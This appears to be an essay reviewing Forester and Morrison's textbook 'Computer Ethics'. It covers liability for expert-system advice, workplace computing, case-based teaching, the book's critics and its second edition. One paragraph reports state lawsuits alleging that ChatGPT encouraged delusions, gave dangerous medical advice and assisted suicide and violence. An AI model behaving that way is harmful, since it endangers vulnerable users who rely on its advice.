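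McCarthy's example also raises the chapter's legal question of who is to blame if a doctor follows such advice and the patient dies. It might be the doctor, the specialists who supplied the rules or the engineers who encoded them. *Expert Systems*, an article in the journal *MIS Quarterly*, warned that all of them could face legal action for negligence or under product liability. To prove negligence, the patient's family must show that somebody failed to take reasonable care. Under strict product liability, they need only show that a defect in the product caused the harm, but a court might decide that advice is a service and not a product. Hyman's *Liability and risk management for defective expert systems* identified the main issue in medicine as how to divide responsibility between the manufacturer and the person who acts on the advice.

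That division assumes that somebody considers the advice before acting on it. *Expert systems present a moral maze*, a column about a report on the subject, said the worst kind were systems that control equipment without human intervention. Its examples included missiles, power stations, and trading computers that might all sell at once.

Eight US states sued OpenAI in October 2026, and Florida had done so in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) reports that the states allege the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to the complaints, the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading" protections for different ages. The courts have yet to settle who is liable for a machine's bad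 advice, but the circumstances differ from those lawyers were discussing in 1990. A doctor using MYCIN could reject its advice, and an investigator could look up the rule behind it. ChatGPT advises the public directly, and it learned from a vast amount of text, so there may be no single rule or specialist to blame. Much therefore depends on what the company told its customers.

In the chapter, Forester and Morrison also ask whether AI is a proper goal at all. The *Bibliography (Computers, Information and Ethics)* records that Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had argued in 1976 that there are tasks computers ought not to do, whether or not they can. He thought computers were too alien to human life to make decisions about it. Moor answered that we should judge computers by their competence at each kind of decision, but leave our basic goals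 and values to people. Another objection was cost. The American and Japanese governments spent heavily on AI in the 1980s, and Coleman noted that Forester and Morrison were particularly sceptical of claims that made "extravagant demands on the public purse".

The chapter concludes with "the limits of hype". Forester later cited a review of commercial forecasts for AI, robots and other products, which found that market researchers had exaggerated nearly every market, sometimes by a factor of hundreds, because they got most of their information from inventors and sellers. This was a fair criticism of what companies were selling in the 1980s, but such doubts are out of date as a guide to what computers could ever do. METR, which tests AI systems, measures the length of task that a system completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities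 are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), it reports that this length rose from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours in November 2026, mostly on software tasks. On METR's coding and optimization tasks, the systems usually match or beat the skilled people it tested.

These systems learn from data instead of following rules that specialists dictate, so Forester and Morrison's criticism of the AI of their day is little evidence for or against them. The progress also does not refute Weizenbaum's objection, because he never based it on what computers were unable to do. METR's measure does not show that people can rely on the systems without checking their work, since a system still fails half the time on tasks at its 27-hour limit.

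### The computerized workplace

Forecasters had been just as wrong about jobs. Forester recalled predictions of a 22-hour working week by 1985. A survey he cited found instead that the average American working week, including travel, had grown from under 41 hours in 1973 to nearly 47 in 1989. That finding needs some caution, since researchers who had Americans keep time diaries found that leisure had increased since the 1960s. Forester accepted that computers were "steadily eroding" opportunities for work, though more slowly than people had feared.

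The chapter's other main concern is the quality of the remaining jobs. Harry Braverman, an American Marxist and former coppersmith, argued in 1974 that managers use machines to separate planning from doing. For example, machinists once decided how to cut a piece of metal, but a computer-controlled tool can de-skill the job by letting a programmer in an office make those decisions while the machinist loads the metal and watches. De-skilling had not gone very far in American metalworking, where a study cited by Forester found that only 11 percent of machine tools were under computer control. It is also not inevitable. Shoshana Zuboff, who studied paper mills and offices in the 1980s, found that computers also produced new information about the work, which employees could use to make more decisions if managers let them.

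The same information lets managers watch their staff. Clerks who know a computer is timing their keystrokes may work faster, but they may also skip whatever it does not count, such as helping a colleague or taking time with a difficult customer. Monitoring can therefore add to stress without improving the work. In his address, Forester also blamed computers for speeding up life in general, which he thought could lead to "technostress", anxiety and burnout.

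Forester and Morrison, both Australian authors, cover repetitive strain injury (RSI), which was a prominent issue in Australia. The term refers to pain in the hands, arms and neck that people link to repeated movements. Fairweather's *Policies for the prevention of repetitive strain injury (RSI) among computer users* lists several other names for it, including occupational overuse injury and cumulative trauma disorder. Reports of RSI rose sharply in Australia in the early 1980s and fell after about 1985, although keyboards were becoming more common. Doctors disagreed about whether the cause was physical damage, unhappiness at work or the compensation system. Bruce Hocking, a doctor at Telecom Australia, found that about 34 percent of its telephonists had reported the injury over five years, compared with about 3 percent of its telegraphists, who typed much faster, so typing speed alone cannot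 explain the difference. Employers who only bought better keyboards may have failed to address other causes, such as how much control the telephonists had over their work.

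## The case-study method, the second edition and university teaching

In each subject chapter of *Computer Ethics*, Forester and Morrison gathered incidents and survey results, drew out the issues, and ended with an invented situation for students to argue over. The jacket text that Meyer copied also mentions role-playing exercises.

Forester and Morrison took many of their incidents from Peter Neumann, a computer scientist who collected reports of failures for the newsletter *Software Engineering Notes*. The philosopher Terrell Ward Bynum pointed this out in his essay for *Teaching Computer Ethics*, which he edited with Maner and Fodor from the proceedings of a 1991 conference. Most of the other incidents came from newspapers and magazines.

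### The disk-wiping virus

Thomas says the discussion scenario in the software theft chapter is about copy-protecting a program with a virus that wipes disks. He gives only this outline, but the virus presumably goes off when someone makes an unauthorised copy.

Most students would probably start with the size of the penalty. A person who copies a $100 program might lose years of work, and the company has detected the offence, judged it and carried out the punishment in its own case. The trap could also misfire, as Forester and Morrison had more reason than most to expect. An honest customer may copy the program as a backup or move it to a new computer. If 100,000 people buy the program and the trap misfires for one in a thousand, 100 of them lose their disks without having done anything wrong.

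It also matters whether the hidden code is really a virus, because a virus can spread to people who never copied the program. In 1986 two brothers who sold software in Lahore, Basit and Amjad Alvi, wrote Brain, one of the first viruses for personal computers. They said they had meant it to protect their medical program from copying. It spread to disks around the world but did not wipe them. In 2005 the record company Sony BMG had to recall copy-protected music CDs that secretly installed software on customers' computers and left them open to attack.

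A warning on the box would let a buyer who dislikes the risk choose another program, but it would not protect an employer whose disk is wiped because a clerk brought in a copy from home.

Students can settle all of this without deciding whether copying is wrong. The scenario makes the copier the victim, so they can easily condemn the company and stop there. Thomas wanted an example about using software people had not paid for. He asked whether people may try a program before buying it, and whether anyone is harmed when someone uses a program they would never have bought and makes it better known. He also noted that few people could afford all the software then on sale.

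A scenario on those questions might begin with a student who copies a $500 statistics program, uses it for one assignment and deletes it. She could not have afforded it, so the maker has lost no sale. The teacher can then change one fact at a time, so that the student keeps the program, takes a job and uses it for paid work, or makes copies for thirty classmates. Students who change their minds at different points will have to explain why, which is harder than condemning someone for wiping a disk.

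### Is a pile of cases an argument?

Reviewers described the book's approach similarly but disagreed about its value. Coleman thought Forester and Morrison had made a powerful argument through the amount of evidence they gathered, although they did not try to work through the ethical issues in a structured way. He warned that a book written this way could lack coherence and that authors could choose examples to suit their politics. He described Forester and Morrison's outlook as democratic, antimilitaristic and opposed to rule by technical experts, and he still recommended the book.

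Selection is the more serious danger, because readers can't see the cases that authors leave out. Errors in a story will come to light if somebody checks it, as happened with the Black Hawk helicopter, but a collection of failures doesn't show how many similar systems were working properly. A teacher can partly correct for this by asking students to find a success to set beside each disaster.

A reviewer of Weckert and Adeney's 1997 textbook was more critical of the 1990 edition. Compared with the textbook, which the reviewer called "unashamedly philosophical", the 1990 edition "reads like a sensational newspaper", with one case of bad behaviour after another and little ethical reflection in between. Bynum had described the book in nearly the same way years earlier but saw this as a virtue. He thought the "gee-whiz" tone would entertain even students who found reading painful.

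He wanted such students to enjoy the start of a course because he had come to think that students should meet troubling cases first and "feel the grip of a problem", after which they would welcome theory instead of fearing it. Most textbooks in applied ethics began with a chapter or two of theory, and he had taught that way himself with some success. On his view, a book of cases is a good first half of a course, and the teacher has to supply the theory that follows.

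### "Pop" ethics and its critics

Bynum described three levels of computer ethics. The first, which he said some people called "pop" computer ethics, aims to make people aware that computers have social and ethical consequences. He was glad that newspapers and television were already doing this. He called the second "para" computer ethics, a term he borrowed from Keith Miller, a computer scientist at the College of William and Mary. Like a paramedic, someone working at this level can make a first assessment. She collects cases, compares them and suggests ways to analyse them. At the third level, scholars apply theories from philosophy, law or the social sciences.

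Bynum placed Forester and Morrison's book at the "para" level rather than the "pop" level. That seems a little generous if Coleman was right that the book lacks structure, because Forester and Morrison apparently left students to do much of the comparing.

Bynum's own complaint was about the hacking chapter. "At the very least, a textbook should do no harm," he wrote, and he feared this one might set off a wave of student break-ins. Forester and Morrison had compared browsing through someone's files to riding a stranger's bicycle for a few metres and putting it back. They also described the equipment hackers used, gave some specific details on how to break in, and referred readers to hackers' manuals. Bynum replied that a hacker who reads patients' records on a doctor's computer is no better than a burglar who picks the office lock and reads the files, since both invade the patients' privacy.

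This is a good answer to the bicycle comparison, but Bynum gave no example of the chapter leading anyone to break into a computer. Thomas thought the same chapter was unfair to hackers. Forester and Morrison were presenting both sides, and Bynum and Thomas each objected to the side he disliked.

The harshest attack came from Gotterbarn (1992), who taught software engineering at East Tennessee State University. *The Use and Abuse of Computer Ethics* called the "pop" approach dangerous. Gotterbarn argued that students who read newspapers already know the horror stories, and that a student who programs the library's computer part-time will not see what a nuclear accident has to do with her. He added that teachers like dilemmas with no good answer, which lead students to conclude that thinking about ethics is a waste of time. One course used the case of a programmer who can pay for her dying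 mother's medicine only by committing computer fraud. Gotterbarn objected that this was no more a problem in computer ethics than beating someone to death with a law book is a problem in legal ethics.

He did not name Forester and Morrison in his text, but he mentioned collections titled "Cautionary Tales", and his notes cite pages 4 and 8 of their book. The first note almost certainly belongs to his remark that a recent work covered everything from the health effects of screens to organised crime, and then claimed that computer ethics had no guiding principles. The second seems to go with a passage he quoted about cash machines, according to which a new device creates "new opportunities for fraudulent activity". He thought the machines also deserved some praise.

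Gotterbarn accepted teaching with cases, and cited work by the psychologist James Rest as showing that they are most effective when teachers and students discuss them as equals. But he wanted cases with enough technical detail to analyse and a main character who is not a crook. In one of his examples, programmers are building a system to record how long ambulances take, so that planners can redraw the districts. They find that many trips have no time recorded, usually because the patient was so ill that the paramedic was too busy keeping them alive to write anything down. If the programmers discard the blanks, the planners will redesign the service without data on the trips that matter most, and if the programmers treat the blanks as zeros, those trips will look instantaneous. A student has to understand the data to see the ethical problem, and there are sensible things she can do about it.

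That is a better exercise than the one about the dying mother. Gotterbarn was less convincing when he asked what unintended mistakes have to do with ethics. Nobody at AECL meant the Therac-25 to burn a patient, but people there chose to rely on software for protection. Gotterbarn himself taught that professionals have an obligation to follow good testing standards, and those standards exist to prevent mistakes.

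Maner (1996), in *Is Computer Ethics Unique?*, repeated several of these objections and did name Forester and Morrison. He accepted that their reports, along with Parker's and Neumann's, left little doubt that computers had led to serious abuse and real catastrophes. But he doubted that examining a profession's "dirty laundry" gives students a balanced view of their responsibilities, because they learn from such cases what to avoid but not what to imitate.

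Later in the same article, Maner used a disaster himself. A hospital computer system in Washington, D.C., broke down on September 19, 1989, exactly 32,768 days after January 1, 1900, because it counted days in a 16-bit space whose highest value was 32,767. Maner asked whether anything similar could happen without a computer. A car's odometer also runs out of digits and returns to zero, but the engine and brakes keep working because they do not depend on it. He concluded that computers can fail in a way that has no good parallel among other machines. The comparison with the odometer turned a story that a reporter could have told just as well into part of an argument, and Forester and Morrison's critics wanted more argument of this kind.

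Floridi and Sanders (2002), in *Mapping the foundationalist debate in computer ethics*, partly defended pop ethics, without mentioning Forester and Morrison. They credited the idea to Bynum but defined it more harshly than he had, as "usually unsystematic and heterogeneous collections of dramatic stories". They agreed with Gotterbarn that it goes no further than listing examples, and that people often use it to support the view that problems in computer ethics have no solution. But they saw little point in offering a solution to someone who is unaware of the problem. They also thought that students should appreciate from the beginning how varied the concerns are, from law to politics, and that a range of cases is useful for this.

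Gotterbarn would reply that everybody was aware of the problem by 1992. That may have been true of viruses and bank fraud, which were often in the news, but students were less likely to have heard of a radiation machine with a faulty counter.

### What changed in the second edition

The contents list of the second edition, which the bookseller's page for Forester and Morrison reproduces, differs from the first in many places.

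| Part of the book | First edition | Second edition |
|---|---|---|
| Opening chapter | Social problems and ethical dilemmas | Rewritten, with new sections on ethical theory, the computer professional and the duties of computing teachers |
| Crime | Ends with improving security | Adds "Fighting Crime with Computers" |
| Hacking | "Some 'great' hacks" | "The Hacker Crackdown" |
| Unreliable computers | "Most information systems are failures"; "Warranties and disclaimers" | "Many Information Systems Are Failures"; new sections on crashes and banking blunders |
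| Privacy | "Computers and elections" | New sections on caller identification and "The Information Mosaic" |
| Artificial intelligence | Seven sections before the discussion | The same seven |
| Work | Jobs, de-skilling, stress and health | Adds "The Productivity Paradox" |
| Discussion material | Suggestions at the end of chapters 2 to 8 | Ten scenarios in a section at the end of the book |
| Appendices | "Star Wars" | The ACM code of ethics and a summary of *Computing Curricula 1991* |

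Forester and Morrison may have kept some of the material whose headings are missing. They may have moved the pages on elections or warranties into other sections, and some chapters may still have ended with questions. The text of the AI chapter may also have changed, even though its headings did not. They did drop the "Star Wars" appendix. The US defense secretary had announced the end of the Strategic Defense Initiative in May 1993, seven months before the new edition came out.

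"Many" is an improvement on "Most", because a collection of failures cannot support a claim about the majority of systems.

In the new first chapter, Forester and Morrison respond to the most obvious criticism, that they offered no help with ethical reasoning. The chapter includes a section called "How Ethical Theory Can Help". How much this section helps depends on whether they apply the theory afterwards, and none of the later headings mentions any. A student who learns about duties and consequences in the first chapter and then reads seven chapters of incidents may well forget the theory before reaching the scenarios.

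The code of ethics is more directly useful. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), an American society of computing professionals, adopted it in 1992. It has 24 rules, each with a short explanation. One requires members to avoid harming others, and its explanation includes the deliberate destruction of files as harm. Another requires them to honour copyrights and patents. A student can use these two rules to conclude that the company with the disk-wiping virus and the person who copied its program were both in the wrong, which the scenario alone would not establish. The code also allows members to use computing resources only with authorisation. This answers the bicycle argument that worried Bynum, at least for anyone who accepts the code.

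The revision did less to address Gotterbarn's other complaints. A few of the new headings sound constructive, such as those on fighting crime with computers and getting a better return from information technology. But Forester and Morrison also added "More Great Software Disasters", and a longer list of subjects cannot have made the book more coherent. The reviewer who compared the book to a sensational newspaper was discussing the first edition, although the second had been out for more than three years, so we cannot use that review to judge whether the additions worked.

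### The book in university courses

The book came out just as American computer science departments began to need books like it. In November 1990, the body that accredits these departments required them to teach the social and ethical implications of computing. The rule applied to every graduate, so an elective could not satisfy it. *Computing Curricula 1991*, a set of recommendations from the ACM and the IEEE Computer Society, suggested 11 hours of lectures on social, ethical and professional issues out of 271 hours of core material, or about 4 percent.

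According to Doris Lidtke's chapter in the collection by Bynum and colleagues, the 11 hours were to cover the history and social context of computing, professional responsibilities, risks and liabilities, and intellectual property. Suggested exercises included a short paper on an incident of computer misuse and a seminar on a case of copyright or patent violation. Forester and Morrison's chapters would have supplied plenty of material for both. The first edition had the least on professional responsibilities, which the second edition covers in its new first chapter and the code.

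A department could also spread the subject across its technical courses, as Miller recommended in the same collection. His example for a first programming course paired the FBI's crime database with the rule that a program should check its input. A 1983 study had found that fewer than half of the database's criminal records were complete, accurate and unambiguous. Students then discussed who is responsible for the accuracy of stored information. A teacher could use Forester and Morrison's "database disasters" in the same way, but would have to work out the technical lesson for each one.

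All this shows that there was a demand for such books, but it doesn't show that teachers chose this one. There seem to be no figures for how many courses assigned it. Deborah Johnson, whose own textbook competed with it, endorsed the second edition in the publisher's notice, calling it "a rich and important resource for teaching" and telling students they would find it lively. Publishers print only favourable endorsements, but praise from a rival is still some evidence of the book's value, and Johnson may have chosen the word "resource" carefully.

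In his 1995 literature survey, *Bibliography (Computers, Information and Ethics)*, the philosopher of technology Carl Mitcham described the first edition as "a fast-paced read" and called the second edition of Johnson's textbook the best general textbook available. In 1996 the philosopher Herman Tavani included Forester and Morrison's second edition in a comparison of five recent coursebooks. Only their book and Johnson's were continuous texts. The other three were collections of readings, each more than 700 pages long.

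By 1991, C. Dianne Martin and Hilary Holz at George Washington University had replaced the textbook in their first-year course with weekly readings because they found a textbook too restricting. In spring 1996, Princeton University's *CS 291* used George Orwell's *1984*, Johnson's textbook and a large anthology that she had edited with Helen Nissenbaum. Students evaluated case studies together with theoretical interpretations of them, which is close to the mixture Bynum had recommended.

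More than twenty years after the book's second edition, Jones (2016), in *Doing the Right Thing*, listed it among twelve standard texts. He thought they shared an approach built from ethical theories, professional codes, the law and social issues. This description suits the second edition better than the first, though ethical theory was never as central for Forester and Morrison as Jones said it was in the field. Jones had doubts about each part of the approach. Professional codes, for example, bind only the members of a professional society, and most people who work in computing do not belong to one. The codes also address individuals, while teams usually build the software.

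Jones proposed that students begin with a case and take it through a series of stages. He based this on his experience teaching students from many countries, not on a test of whether they learned more. In the case of the disk-wiping virus, students would first look at the technology and the business behind it, including what the program costs and whether the trap can distinguish a backup from a pirated copy. Next they would identify the values at stake and check whether a company can legally destroy a customer's files. They would then consider what a programmer should do if her employer told her to write the trap. They would compare solutions only after these steps. At this point they would probably bring up a free trial version or a cheap student licence, along with the questions about unpaid use that Thomas had missed in the original scenario.
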